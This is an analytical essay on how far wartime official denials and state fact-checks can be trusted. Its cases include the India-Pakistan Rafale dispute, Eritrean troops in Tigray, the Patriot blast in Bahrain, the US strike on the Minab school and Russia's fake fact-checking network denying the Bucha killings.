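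Several foreign sources support the claim that India lost a Rafale. According to The Express Tribune's *UK magazine listing points to loss of four Indian Rafales* (2026), a senior French intelligence official told CNN within days that Pakistan had shot one down. This is good evidence because France makes the Rafale and has an interest in denying that a Chinese-built fighter beat it. US officials said India had lost at least two jets, including a Rafale, and the head of France's armed forces later confirmed the loss of one Rafale, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *印度不肯公布战损，英国报告：印军“阵风”又少3架* (2026). China also has an interest in the matter, since it sells the J-10 fighters that Pakistan flew.

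Analysts who have since studied the battle agree that India lost aircraft. The Swiss Centre for Military History and Perspective Studies concluded that Pakistan shot down several Indian fighters, at least one of them a Rafale, and won the opening night. NDTV's *India's air superiority forced Pak to seek ceasefire during Operation Sindoor* (2026) emphasises the study's finding that India later gained clear air superiority. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London linked the Indian losses to a long-range Chinese missile, according to The Wire's *Long-range Export Version of Chinese Missile Led to Loss of Indian Aircraft*.

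Indian officials still deny that any Rafale went down. In June 2026 they pointed to an air force tender for five months of maintenance and support, with about 2,250 flying hours, for all 36 Rafales that India bought. Prokerala's *'Disinformation debunked'* (2026) reports their argument that the tender would have covered fewer aircraft if India had lost any. Procurement documents are normally better evidence than denials, but this one is weaker because the air force wrote it a year into a public argument about how many Rafales India still had, and a support contract can cover a fleet as it stands on paper. The flying hours don't settle the question either, since they come to about 62 per aircraft for 36 jets and 70 for 32.

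The aviation publication FlightGlobal listed 32 active Indian Rafales in its November 2026 directory, down from 35 in the previous edition. Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026) notes that the same directory lowered its count of Pakistan's Erieye radar aircraft from nine to seven. India's defence ministry rejected the Rafale figure, according to Madhyamam's *FlightGlobal says active IAF Rafale jets down to 32* (2026).

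The directory is weak evidence for either side. It draws on a database built from aircraft sightings, flight tracking and public defence information, and gives no reason for the change, according to 凤凰网. An aircraft can leave an "active" list without being shot down. If all the missing Rafales had gone down in May 2025, India would have lost four, one more than Pakistan claimed. Most of the drop also came between two editions published after the fighting.

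India lost fighters on the first night, as its most senior officer admitted. At least one was very probably a Rafale, though India disputes this. Pakistan's claim of three Rafales has no comparable support, and the total is unknown. President Trump's figure of seven jets doesn't settle the total, because he did not say whose they were.

India's claims about Pakistani losses have the same problem. The head of the Indian Air Force later said that India had destroyed at least five fighters and, from 300 km away, one large surveillance aircraft. According to Janes, the defence publication, he showed satellite images of the strikes on ground targets but no visual evidence of the aircraft losses.

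### Pakistan's claims and corrections

Pakistan's government also made claims that it reportedly retracted or that India disputed. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that Pakistan had captured Indian soldiers, then retracted the statement, according to Indian officials quoted by PTI. At a briefing on 11 May, Pakistan's military spokesman played a clip as evidence that Indian news channels had admitted that Indian airbases were destroyed. The Indian unit replied that he had used a short, edited excerpt from a report about a Pakistani airfield, according to News On AIR's *PIB Fact Check exposes Pakistan’s false claims using doctored Indian news footage* (2025). Both accounts come from the opposing government, but anyone with the full broadcast can check the second.

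Pakistan's position was better supported in the case of the port of Karachi. Overnight into 9 May, several Indian television channels announced that the Indian Navy had destroyed the port. The port authority called the reports baseless on X that morning, but a few hours later its account posted that an Indian strike had caused losses. *Karachi Port Trust X account hacked* (The Week, 2025) recounts that the post was then deleted and the account said it had been hacked. Soch Fact Check confirmed the hack with the port's spokesperson and concluded that no attack had taken place. The false post had been up for nearly an hour on a genuine government account, against that government's interest, and Indian outlets had quoted it.

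Pakistan's foreign office accused the Indian state of encouraging such "disinformation" to create a pretext for aggression, according to Arab News' *Indian state encouraging ‘disinformation’ to create pretext for aggression against Pakistan* (2025). The port story was false, but that doesn't show the Indian state was behind it.

The Pakistani information ministry's fact-checking account is harder to assess than the Indian unit because nobody appears to have published a count of its verdicts from these four days.

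### What the Indian unit left alone

Alt News counted 68 fact checks about the operation in the unit's posts on X from 7 to 16 May, about 11% of the unit's output for all of 2025. Only two concerned media outlets, according to Alt News' *As Indian media made false, outrageous claims, PIB looked the other way* (2025). Alt News evidently meant Indian outlets, since it also describes two checks that named Al Jazeera. A further check used a screenshot from an India Today bulletin with the channel's name blurred out.

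The unit did not correct the Karachi story or reports that India was attacking Islamabad and that Pakistan's prime minister had surrendered. It warned people about video-game footage on social media but did not check the channel Aaj Tak, which aired similar footage as real. Several channels also wrongly reported that a schoolteacher killed by Pakistani shelling in Kashmir was a terrorist.

Alt News is in dispute with the authorities because its co-founder, Mohammed Zubair, faces several police cases, but its examples are specific and other fact-checkers had debunked many of the same broadcasts. In the unit's defence, some newsrooms ignored the corrections it did make. The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* reports that India's Network of Women in Media complained about this. Still, the unit corrected falsehoods that hurt India far more readily than those that flattered it, so even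 a reader who saw only its accurate verdicts would have got a lopsided picture of who was spreading false news.

### Blocked pages

The Indian government has most often reported that more than 1,400 web addresses were blocked during the operation, a figure the minister gave to parliament in July 2025, according to The Week's *Over 1400 URLs spreading anti-India content blocked during Op Sindoor* (2025). The figure often appears beside another, as in IANS's *PIB Fact Check Unit Debunks 2,913 Fake Claims*. But 2,913 was the unit's total number of fact checks on all subjects up to April 2026, and Journeyline's *Over 1,400 URLs blocked for fake news during Operation Sindoor* (2026) gives it as the total "so far". For the operation itself, the government told parliament only that the unit had checked "many posts".

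The unit worked closely with the armed forces and the censors. A Hindi answer to parliament, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *ऑपरेशन सिंदूर संबंधी दुष्प्रचार को रोकना* (2025), describes a round-the-clock control room where PIB officials sat with representatives of the army, navy and air force. The ministry's *Efficacy of Various Media Units* (2025) says that after checking false claims, the unit promptly sent the links to the platforms "for appropriate action". The same document sorts the blocked material into false or misleading "anti-India news content", communally sensitive content mainly from accounts in Pakistan, and content inciting people against the armed forces.

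Neither answer lists the blocked addresses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the material was false. The second and third categories don't depend on whether the material is false. About 20 addresses were blocked for every fact check that Alt News counted. One check can cover many copies of a post, but published verdicts probably don't account for all the blocks.

X separately reported orders to block more than 8,000 accounts in India. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) says these included the accounts of three news outlets, Free Press Kashmir, The Kashmiriyat and Maktoob Media. The orders also covered international news organisations, according to JURIST's *India censorship spurs concerns amid military tensions with Pakistan* (2025).

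The best-documented block followed an article The Wire published on 8 May about CNN's report that, according to a French official, Pakistan had shot down a Rafale. The next day internet providers blocked The Wire's whole website, and Yachmeneva (2025), in *India blocked The Wire amid military conflict with Pakistan*, confirmed the block on at least five networks. That evening the information ministry wrote that the article was the reason and that it was technically unable to block a single page. The Wire took the article down under protest to get its site back. CNN's story stayed available in India throughout. Three weeks later General Chauhan confirmed that India had lost jets on the night of the reported shootdown, though not that a Rafale was among them.

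## Official denials that later evidence contradicted

General Chauhan admitted India's jet losses three weeks after they happened, and other governments have taken far longer to make such admissions. The best-documented cases of official denials proving false concern a state's own losses, its strikes on civilians and the conduct of its allies. Russia's denials about the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha also fit this pattern.

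### Eritrean soldiers in Tigray

Ethiopia's federal government imposed a communications blackout in Tigray on 4 November 2020, the first day of the war, according to Media Manipulation Casebook's *Dueling Information Campaigns* (2021). The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which ruled the region, soon accused neighbouring Eritrea of sending troops to fight on the government's side. For months, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed and other officials denied this or spoke of allied forces without naming Eritrea, according to JURIST. Eritrea's foreign minister told Reuters that his country was "not part of the conflict".

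According to DFRLab's *Eritrean report uses fact-checking tropes to dismiss evidence as "disinformation"* (2021), the government's Emergency Fact Check account cautioned the media against using eyewitness testimony because TPLF operatives might have "infiltrated" the refugees fleeing the region. The documented denials about Eritrean troops came from Abiy and other officials, so this evidence does not support attributing them to the account.

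The warning may still have done harm. With the lines cut, refugees were among the few people who could describe what was happening in Tigray. Nobody could disprove that some of them "might" be operatives, and that suspicion cast doubt on true and false testimony equally. A reader who followed the advice would have discounted the main evidence about the Eritreans without reading a single false statement about them.

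The worst allegation concerned Axum, a town in Tigray where Amnesty International reported atrocities by Eritrean soldiers. Supporters of the Ethiopian government attacked the report. The state-run *Ethiopian Herald* claimed that USAID, the US aid agency, had sent investigators to Axum and found no evidence of a massacre. USAID replied that it had "neither conducted an investigation nor sent a team", according to a press article in the files of Canada's Foreign Interference Commission. According to the same article, pro-government accounts posted about 12,500 tweets with hashtags attacking Amnesty.

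In *Are other nations involved in the war in Tigray?*, a Deutsche Welle fact check dated 19 March 2021, Bekele and Steinwehr (2021) rejected the Ethiopian government's claim that the war was solely a domestic matter. That month Abiy admitted that Eritrean troops had crossed the border, and Janes quotes him as adding that "we do not condone any wrongdoing by Eritrean forces on our people". He did not accuse them of specific atrocities, and he relayed Eritrea's explanation that it had to secure border positions that Ethiopia's army had vacated. On 24 March Ethiopia's own human rights commission reported that Eritrean soldiers had killed more than 100 civilians in Axum on 28 and 29 November 2020.

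Ethiopian officials continued to issue denials after the admission. About 22 months into the war, the TPLF said that Eritrean troops had entered the country to join a new operation, and Ethiopia's ambassador to the United States dismissed the claim, according to Garowe Online's *Ethiopia*. After the warring parties signed a peace accord that November, Garowe Online's *Getachew* mentioned reports that some Eritrean soldiers had left Shire and Axum. Those reports are evidence against the ambassador's denial but don't disprove it, since the soldiers might have been there since 2020.

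In early February 2026 Abiy told parliament that the Eritrean army had "massacred our youth in Axum", demolished houses in Shire and looted factories in Adwa, according to Newsday. By then, more than five years after the killings, the two governments had fallen out and Ethiopia was pressing for access to the Red Sea, which it had lost when Eritrea seceded. Eritrea's information minister called the statement "cheap and despicable lies" and recalled that Abiy and his commanders had once showered praise and state medals on the Eritrean army.

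Abiy's denial of the Eritrean presence suited Ethiopia while Eritrea was an ally, and his accusation against Eritrea suited it after the alliance broke down. The 2026 statement is credible because it agrees with what Amnesty and the human rights commission had reported five years earlier. Someone who relied on the prime minister would have learned of the Eritrean troops after more than four months, and of the Axum massacre only in 2026.

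### The explosion in Bahrain

In the early hours of 9 March 2026, ten days into the US and Israeli war on Iran, an explosion damaged homes in Mahazza, a neighbourhood on the Bahraini island of Sitra. It injured 32 people, including a two-month-old. Bahrain's interior and health ministries blamed an Iranian drone, which was plausible because Iran was attacking an oil refinery on the same island that night. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, has collected their statements.

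Other reports said that an American Patriot air-defence missile had missed its target and hit the neighbourhood. US Central Command responded on X the same day, attributing the story to Russian and Iranian media and labelling it "LIE", according to IBTimes UK's *Bahrain Missile Strike Report Challenges Iran Blame, Suggests US-Operated Patriot Missile* (2026). Under "What really happened", it wrote that "An Iranian drone struck a residential neighborhood", cited Bahrain's government and ended with "TRUTH". Turkish state media and outlets in Pakistan and India had also carried the Patriot story, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon shoots down Russian and Iranian ‘lie’*, but Central Command named only the two hostile countries.

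Three researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California then worked out what had happened from public material, and Reuters had outside experts check their work. *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026) sets out the reasoning.

They started from a video shot from an apartment building in Riffa, Bahrain's second-largest city, and posted at around 2 a.m. It shows a Patriot missile flying low across the sky, beside the much steeper smoke trail of an earlier one. The low-flying missile tips downward and passes behind a building, and 1.3 seconds later there is a flash.

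They used satellite images of the battery near the camera to find out whose missile it was. The battery had been there since at least August 2009, and Bahrain had no Patriots of its own before 2024. The site also has unpaved roads and protective walls, like US batteries elsewhere in the region, such as the one at Al-Udeid in Qatar. Bahrain's own sites have paved roads and permanent buildings.

Next they estimated where the missile was when it disappeared behind a roof. The line of sight over the roof rose at 2.0 degrees, and the missile was between 5.4 and 6.1 km from the camera, depending on the launcher. At those distances a 2-degree line rises 190 to 215 metres. The camera was about 40 metres above sea level, so the missile was roughly 240 metres above sea level and falling. It still had 1.0 to 1.7 km to go to the damaged streets. At an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 km per second, it would have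 covered 1.4 to 1.7 km in the 1.3 seconds before the flash, so it was over or very near Mahazza when something exploded.

The soundtrack offers a separate check. The clip runs for 19 seconds after the flash and contains no audible bang. Sound travels about 6.5 km in that time, so the explosion was farther away than that. The damaged streets are about 7.4 km from the camera, and sound from there would have taken almost 22 seconds to arrive.

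The damage also counts against a drone hitting the ground. The Shahed-136, a common Iranian attack drone, carries a 50 kg warhead and usually explodes on impact, which would leave one badly damaged spot. The researchers found no crater, and the damage was spread over four streets. Fragments had also pierced the wall of a house about 120 metres farther along the missile's line of flight. An older type of Patriot, the PAC-2, has an 84 kg warhead that scatters metal fragments, while the newer PAC-3 carries only about 330 grams of explosive charge, so the researchers thought the missile was more likely a PAC-2. Its motor had almost burned out by then, with at most 36 kg of propellant left.

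Dawn's *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026) carries a Reuters report on researchers who had "moderate-to-high confidence" that a US-operated Patriot was passing over the neighbourhood when the explosion happened. Based on the pattern on the ground, they also believed that the missile caused most of the damage. Reuters showed the work to two experts on target analysis and a Patriot specialist, and none disputed the conclusion. A digital forensics professor found no obvious sign that the video was fake.

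### What is still in dispute

In a reply to Reuters on 21 March, Bahrain's government acknowledged for the first time that a Patriot missile had been involved. It said that the missile had successfully intercepted an Iranian drone and saved lives, and that neither the missile nor the drone had caused the damage by hitting the ground directly. It denied any misfire, declined to say whose missile it was, and did not explain why its account had omitted the Patriot for 12 days. Neither Bahrain nor Washington had offered evidence that a drone was there.

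Lewis and colleagues considered four explanations:

1. The battery fired two missiles at one target, and one of them failed and exploded over the houses.
2. The missile hit a real drone flying low over the neighbourhood, as Bahrain now maintains.
3. The crew fired at a false radar signal.
4. The missile missed and fell into the sea, and a drone exploded over the neighbourhood by itself.

They thought a failed missile was the most likely explanation. The missile flew much lower than the one fired just before it, which suggests a fault, though they could not rule out that the crew had aimed low on purpose. They called the drone explanation less convincing, partly because nobody had found drone debris.

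The missing debris is the weakest part of their case. Neither they nor Reuters found pictures of Patriot fragments. But several people in Bahrain refused to talk to Reuters for fear of reprisals, and Human Rights Watch has documented arrests there for posting videos of attacks, so the lack of photographs is weak evidence that there were no fragments in the street. The spread of the damage shows that something exploded in the air, but this would also have happened if a Patriot had hit a drone. Only the fragments that continued along the missile's path favour a Patriot exploding alone, and they are not conclusive.

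Neither account supports Central Command's post. The post called the Patriot story a lie, but a Patriot was involved. It is still unclear whether the missile "missed", as the Russian and Iranian reports stated. Central Command also cited Bahrain's government in saying that a drone struck the neighbourhood, but that government's revised account is that neither a drone nor a missile hit the ground directly.

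Central Command may have made an honest mistake. Reuters could not establish whether the cause would have been apparent to US and Bahraini forces during a night of Iranian attacks. But calling a claim a "LIE" implies knowing the truth, and if Central Command was unsure, it could have said it was looking into the matter. It had not corrected the post when Reuters published its report, and it did not immediately answer the agency's questions. In July, Airwars still graded the case "contested".

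### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the same war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to Frankel (2026) in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. President Trump publicly blamed Iran.

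His own military's investigators soon contradicted him. By 11 March, two US officials had described preliminary findings that American forces had struck the school, as The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) recounts, and other officials suggested that outdated targeting data was the reason. Iranian state media had released a video of the strike that appeared to show Tomahawks, the long-range cruise missiles that US forces use, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Iran had as much reason as the United States to shape the story, but outsiders could examine its footage.

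The White House replied through a spokesperson rather than a "truth" post. The spokesperson said that the investigation was ongoing and that the United States does not target civilians (Michigan Public, 2026). On 10 March, the White House also said that the Defense Department would release a full report (Amnesty International USA, 2026).

That report has not appeared. The Pentagon raised the inquiry to a higher level and gave it to an official it has not named. Members of Congress say this official submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since (Egypt Independent, 2026). On 19 May a US commander called the investigation "complex" because the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base, and said it was nearly finished (Stewart and Zengerle, Reuters, 2026).

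In late June Trump said that he had not read the report and had seen nothing to make him believe that the United States had carried out the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). More than three months after his own investigators contradicted his accusation, he had still not withdrawn it. A letter dated 13 July, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), gave the Pentagon a week to hand over the complete investigation and a version fit for public release. Senators from both parties later added a clause to the annual defence bill that would freeze most of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until he complied, WOKV reported.

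Officials involved in the review described its findings to Bloomberg in September, blaming old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on an AI targeting system, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) added that US officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet, so this claim needs independent confirmation. If it is true, people in the government knew the US was responsible while the president was blaming Iran.

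In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold back the Minab school report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months (relayed in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). On 17 November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined the legality of the strike using the "available evidence". By early December the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

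The inquiry reached a conclusion that embarrassed the president, which a government press office rarely does. Its investigators had no verdict to defend, and they interviewed planners and commanders. But the department that investigated also decides when the public may read the result, so what is known comes mostly from leaks and outsiders. For instance, Airwars published the names and ages of the dead while the Pentagon was silent, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

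### Central Command denials that held up

Central Command was right in other cases, including some where Iran's claims were far-fetched. In an undated post from earlier in the war, it listed Iranian claims that US forces were withdrawing and that Iran had sunk an American destroyer, shot down American fighters and killed 100 Marines. It called them "ALL LIES", according to MEAWW's *CENTCOM debunks Iran’s claim of shooting down US F-15* (2026).

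IRIA's *Iran shoots down US fighter jet, search continues for missing crew* (2026) puts the US toll on 31 March at 13 service members killed in combat operations and 348 wounded. Those are American figures, but the United States could hardly have hidden 100 dead Marines from their families, their home towns and the press. The denial about the destroyer has not been separately checked by an outside source, but it is believable because a destroyer carries about 300 people and its loss would also be hard to hide. As for the withdrawal, US forces were still striking Iran in April.

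The denials about aircraft need more careful reading. On 22 March, after Iran's army said it had fired a missile at an F-15 fighter near Hormuz Island, Central Command called the shootdown rumour false in a post marked "FACT CHECK" and wrote, "No US fighter aircraft have been shot down by Iran." Iranian officials had said only that they were still trying to confirm the outcome.

Central Command worded its March denial precisely. The United States had lost three F-15Es over Kuwait, but allied forces had shot them down by mistake, and Central Command had admitted it. The first confirmed loss of a crewed American fighter inside Iran came on 3 April, 12 days after the post, according to FDD's Long War Journal's *Iran downs US fighter jet, 1 crew member recovered* (2026). The April shootdown therefore doesn't contradict the March denial, and no one has shown that the denial was false when Central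 Command made it.

A Central Command post dated 2 April is harder to judge. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had claimed to have shot down an "enemy" fighter over Qeshm Island. The command replied that "All U.S. fighter aircraft are accounted for" and that the Guards had made the same false claim at least half a dozen times, according to a press report that Versa Tecnologia (2026) republished. Three days later, the command's press release *U.S. Continues Strikes into Iran After Successful Rescue of F-15E Aircrew* (2026) stated that an F-15E "was shot down April 2". The Long War Journal dates the shootdown to 3 April, possibly because it was already 3 April in Iran but still 2 April at the command's headquarters in Florida.

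The order of events is unclear, so Central Command's post may have been true when it was published. It may also have been right about Qeshm, because the Guards had said they hit an F-35, while the wreckage in the pictures came from an F-15. Even so, "accounted for" was out of date within a day or so, and anyone who relied on it the next morning would have been wrong. Six false claims were a fair reason to doubt the seventh, but Central Command presented them alongside its factual claim, and Iran did then bring down a fighter.

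It also had a good reason to say little afterwards, because one of the two crew members was missing inside Iran until a rescue mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Downed over Iran, A-10 Crashes in Region*. The press release came out once both were safe. US officials had already confirmed the loss to reporters on 3 April, so the public waited about a day for this admission, compared with 12 days for Bahrain's and months for Ethiopia's.

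### Why these cases give no error rate

These cases can't show how often governments lie in war. They are known only because someone exposed them, and nobody has a list of the denials that were true or of the false ones that went unnoticed.

The number of denials exposed as false is not enough to tell how often a military headquarters issues false denials, because it also depends on how many denials the headquarters issues and what share of the false ones outsiders expose. If a headquarters issued 300 denials, 2% were false, and outsiders exposed half of those, three would be exposed (300 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 3). Three would also be exposed if it issued 30 denials, half were false, and outsiders exposed a fifth of those (30 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3).

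The chance of exposure also varies widely from place to place. Bahrain acknowledged the Patriot after someone in a Riffa apartment happened to film it. The blackout in Tigray kept most such evidence from getting out. The United States appears often in these cases partly because its officials talk to reporters and its senators write letters of protest. A state that arrests people for filming will have fewer of its falsehoods exposed, and may therefore look more honest.

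Denials that held up are also a biased sample. Outsiders can most easily confirm a denial when a lie would have been almost impossible to keep up, such as a denial that 100 Marines had died. Accuracy in those cases is weak evidence that a denial about a single missile over a blacked-out neighbourhood is true.

A fair test would list every denial that one body posted in a fixed period, before anyone knew how the cases turned out, and sort them by type of claim. Central Command's posts would suit this test well because they are dated and often call a claim simply true or false. Many cases, possibly including the claim that a drone struck Mahazza, would stay unresolved, and the test would have to report them as such. If 60 of 100 denials proved true, 10 proved false and 30 stayed unresolved, the error rate would be between 10% and 40%.

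## Russia's state fact checks and their effect on readers

The false or doubtful denials about Tigray, Bahrain and Minab came from named officials, spokespeople or commands. Russia also denied in its own name that its troops had killed civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, in 2022. But channels, websites and television programmes that looked like independent fact-checkers backed up Russia's denial.

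### How the network grew

RT, Russia's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, opened a website section called Factcheck in 2017 to rebut claims critical of Russia. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the authorities launched several websites and social media channels that labelled criticism of their response fake. The invasion of Ukraine then made such fact checks routine.

The Telegram channel War on Fakes launched on the eve of the invasion. By early May 2022 it had more than 700,000 subscribers, at least seven sister channels and websites in six languages, according to DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* (2022). The defence ministry had reposted the channel dozens of times, and Russian embassies had shared its posts hundreds of times.

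*Fake Russian fact-checkers spread propaganda about the war in Ukraine* (Anastasovska, 2023) notes that War on Fakes described its founders only as "administrators of several Russian non-political Telegram channels". But in July 2023 the Council of the European Union (2023) linked the site to the Russian state when it sanctioned Timofey Vasiliev, a department head at the Russian nonprofit ANO Dialog. According to the Council's reasons, published on EUR-Lex, Moscow's city IT department founded Dialog in 2019, the nonprofit has ties to the presidential administration, and Vasiliev runs the War on Fakes web domains. Vasiliev later took a senior post in Dialog's next fact-checking project, which fits the EU's account.

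Soon after the invasion, television began running fact checks too. Channel One, one of Russia's most popular channels, started a weekly show called *AntiFake*. Its host, who used to present home-video clips, now questions supposed experts about Ukrainian and Western "fakes". RT ran a segment called "Stop Fake", which is also the name of an independent Ukrainian fact-checker. The foreign ministry posted short videos called "Your Daily #Fake". The All-Russia People's Front, a movement headed by President Putin, ran a site where users could upload supposed Western fakes and win music or television subscriptions for the "best patriotic content".

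Russia then took its state fact checks abroad. At a Moscow forum in November 2024, the state news agency TASS and a sister organisation of Dialog signed a memorandum to found the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), according to World Youth Festival's *Dialogue on Fakes 2.0 Forum Presented Concept of International Fact-Checking Association*. EDMO's *Putin's new plan to undermine fact checking* notes that the GFCN set itself up in opposition to existing coalitions of fact-checkers. Its initials differ by one letter from those of the IFCN, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, according to Euronews (2025).

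GFCN had 55 experts from 37 countries in 2025, according to *GFCN Announces the Launch of Free Educational Projects for Fact-Checkers Worldwide*. By November 2026 it claimed more than 130 from 55 countries. That month Google blocked its account, citing sanctions (Миронов, 2026, *Международные фактчекеры объявили, что Google незаконно заблокировал их аккаунт*). The Russian embassy in Washington called this censorship and said GFCN itself was not on any sanctions list (Казаков, 2026, *Посольство РФ осудило блокировку Google-аккаунта ассоциации по фактчекингу*). Dialog, which co-founded GFCN, is on both the EU and US lists.

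Few people followed GFCN directly, at least at first. Respublica's *Fake fact-checking* (2025), a reprint from the EU's EUvsDisinfo project, reported that GFCN had 92 followers on X and at most 14 views on any of its YouTube videos. EUvsDisinfo is not neutral about Russia, but those counts were public. GFCN also doesn't need a large audience of its own, because TASS can report its findings as those of an international association, and readers may not know that TASS helped found it.

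### What the posts copy and what they leave out

The posts copy the most noticeable features of fact checks and open-source investigations. Many carry a large red "Fake" stamp or set a "Fake" beside the "Truth", a layout DFRLab compares to that of the American site Snopes. Others mark points of interest on satellite images, as open-source investigators do, and add links and pictures as evidence.

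Russia's state fact checks often leave out information that readers would need to check them. Anastasovska found no named author, masthead, contact details or address on the War on Fakes website. As a result, people the site accuses of lying and readers who find mistakes have nobody to ask for a correction.

GFCN does name its contributors, but this hasn't made its articles reliable. One article claimed that a 2024 EU opinion survey, the Eurobarometer, found that only 13% of Romanians favoured Ukraine's status as a candidate for EU membership. Deutsche Welle (DW) checked the survey and found much higher support for EU policy on Ukraine. Another article called the Soros family the "shadow organizer" of protests against President Trump in April 2025, because their foundation had given grants to two of the groups involved. DW found that those grants had paid for the groups' general work, not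 for the protests.

DFRLab found that some of the network's posts were true or partly true, while others labelled real news as fake. It also found debunkings of "Ukrainian" videos that no Ukrainian source had spread. These posts are right that the videos are fake, but they dishonestly blame Ukraine for the forgeries. A fact-checker who tested only whether a video was genuine would agree with the post and miss the false accusation.

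### The denial of the Bucha killings

Russian troops left Bucha at the end of March 2022, and pictures of dead civilians in its streets soon spread worldwide. War on Fakes published an analysis claiming that the troops had gone before the bodies appeared. DFRLab's Roman Osadchuk calls this "a classic example" of the method in Diálogo Américas' *How Kremlin Uses False Fact Checks to Spread Disinformation*. Diálogo Américas is a US military magazine, so it is not a neutral source either, but a UN report in 2022 and several independent news organisations documented killings of civilians by Russian troops in the town.

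Other channels offered different stories about Bucha. Antifake Osnova shared a video of a mannequin that supposedly showed someone staging a corpse there, but the clip came from a Russian actor preparing for a film. Pro-government channels also claimed that the bodies were actors. According to Diálogo Américas, the American site PolitiFact found in August 2022 that War on Fakes had published so many false claims that some contradicted each other.

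The contradictions don't seem to have bothered everyone. In a 2022 interview with researchers, a Russian pensioner in his early seventies brought up the killings unprompted. He knew almost nothing about the event and wasn't sure whether the town was called "Busha or Bucha", but he had learned a reason to dismiss it. He was certain the scene was fake because of "the way the bodies were arranged".

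GFCN revived the denial in autumn 2026 by disputing names on Bucha's memorial. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, reported on 2 October that GFCN had found 42 people on the memorial who died in the nearby towns of Hostomel and Irpin. GFCN said that 73 others had left no trace online or in leaked official databases and might have been invented. Six days later the state television site Vesti put the number of "disputed" names at 198 or more. It reported that some belonged to people with links to Ukraine's army, police or security service, and that GFCN had asked the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine to check the list.

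This looks more like a real fact check than the mannequin post did, because it includes counts, categories and a request for outside review. Some of the points may be right, since a memorial can contain errors. But a person who died in Irpin may well have been killed by the same army. The missing online traces prove little, because many people, especially older ones, leave none that a stranger could find. A link to the army or police does not show how someone died, and shooting a captured soldier is also a war crime. If every objection held, the memorial's label would need correcting, but the UN's findings would stand.

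The new version is also hard to reconcile with the old one, because if the bodies in the street were actors, there would be no dead soldiers among them to identify. The Lithuanian news site 15min rated the revived claims false in a fact check titled *Dar viena melagienų virtinė apie Bučą* ("Another string of lies about Bucha").

### An experiment with Russian readers

It is hard to tell from subscriber counts whether such posts change minds. Researchers tested this in an online experiment with 2,949 people in Russia between 26 September and 2 October 2023. They preregistered the study, recording their predictions before collecting the data, so they could not present a chance finding as something they had expected.

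Each participant read one of four news stories, presented as a post from an invented Telegram channel called "Our Town". Two were about a Russian missile attack in Ukraine, one blaming the damage on the Russian government and the other on Ukrainian air defence. The other two were about inflation in Russia, one stressing how high it was and the other playing it down. Half of the eight groups read only a story, and the other half also read a debunking from the opposite political side. Pro-government debunkings imitated War on Fakes, while anti-government ones imitated Provereno.Media, an independent Russian fact-checker. Comparing a group that saw a debunking with the group that saw the same story alone shows the debunking's effect.

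Participants rated how credible the story was and how much they trusted the media in general. They also rated their agreement with four statements: that Russia was responsible for the war, that Ukraine was, that the West was, and that the conflict was too complicated to name a culprit. The researchers used agreement with the last statement to measure refusal to assign blame.

| Outcome | Effect of a debunking |
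|---|---|
| Credibility of the story, average of all four debunkings | Down 0.25 |
| Credibility of the story, pro-government debunking about the war | Down 0.47 |
| General trust in the media | No detectable change |
| Blame placed on Russia, Ukraine or the West | No detectable change |
| Refusal to assign blame, all participants | Up 0.15 |
| Refusal to assign blame, government critics | Up 0.27 to 0.43, depending on how the researchers defined a critic |

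The blame scale runs from minus two, for strong disagreement, to plus two. A rise of 0.15 is equivalent to about one person in seven moving up a point and nobody else changing their answer. The researchers describe the credibility scale as one to four in one place and minus two to two in another. On either scale, a drop of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four lowering their rating by a point, and a drop of 0.47 to nearly one in two doing so. These are moderate effects for a single post.

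The other three debunkings lowered credibility by 0.16 to 0.24. The researchers suspect that the pro-government war post worked so much better because it appealed to national pride by presenting criticism of the attack as an insult to Russia. That is plausible, but there was only one post of each kind, so its wording may have mattered as much as its subject. The average effects of the war and inflation debunkings did not differ significantly.

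The anti-government debunkings also lowered credibility, so the format works whoever uses it. This helps independent fact-checkers who can still reach Russian readers. But honest and dishonest fact checks seem to work in much the same way, and a reader who sees only a story and its debunking has little means of telling which kind of fact check it is.

### Giving up on judging

Refusal to assign blame rose only among the government's critics, defined in four ways: people critical of Putin (a rise of 0.36), people critical of his party, United Russia (0.43), people who supported none of the parties in parliament (0.33) and people who didn't trust television (0.27). These groups overlap heavily, so the four results are not independent evidence. Critics were a minority in the sample, where more than 62% supported Putin, so the estimates for them are less precise.

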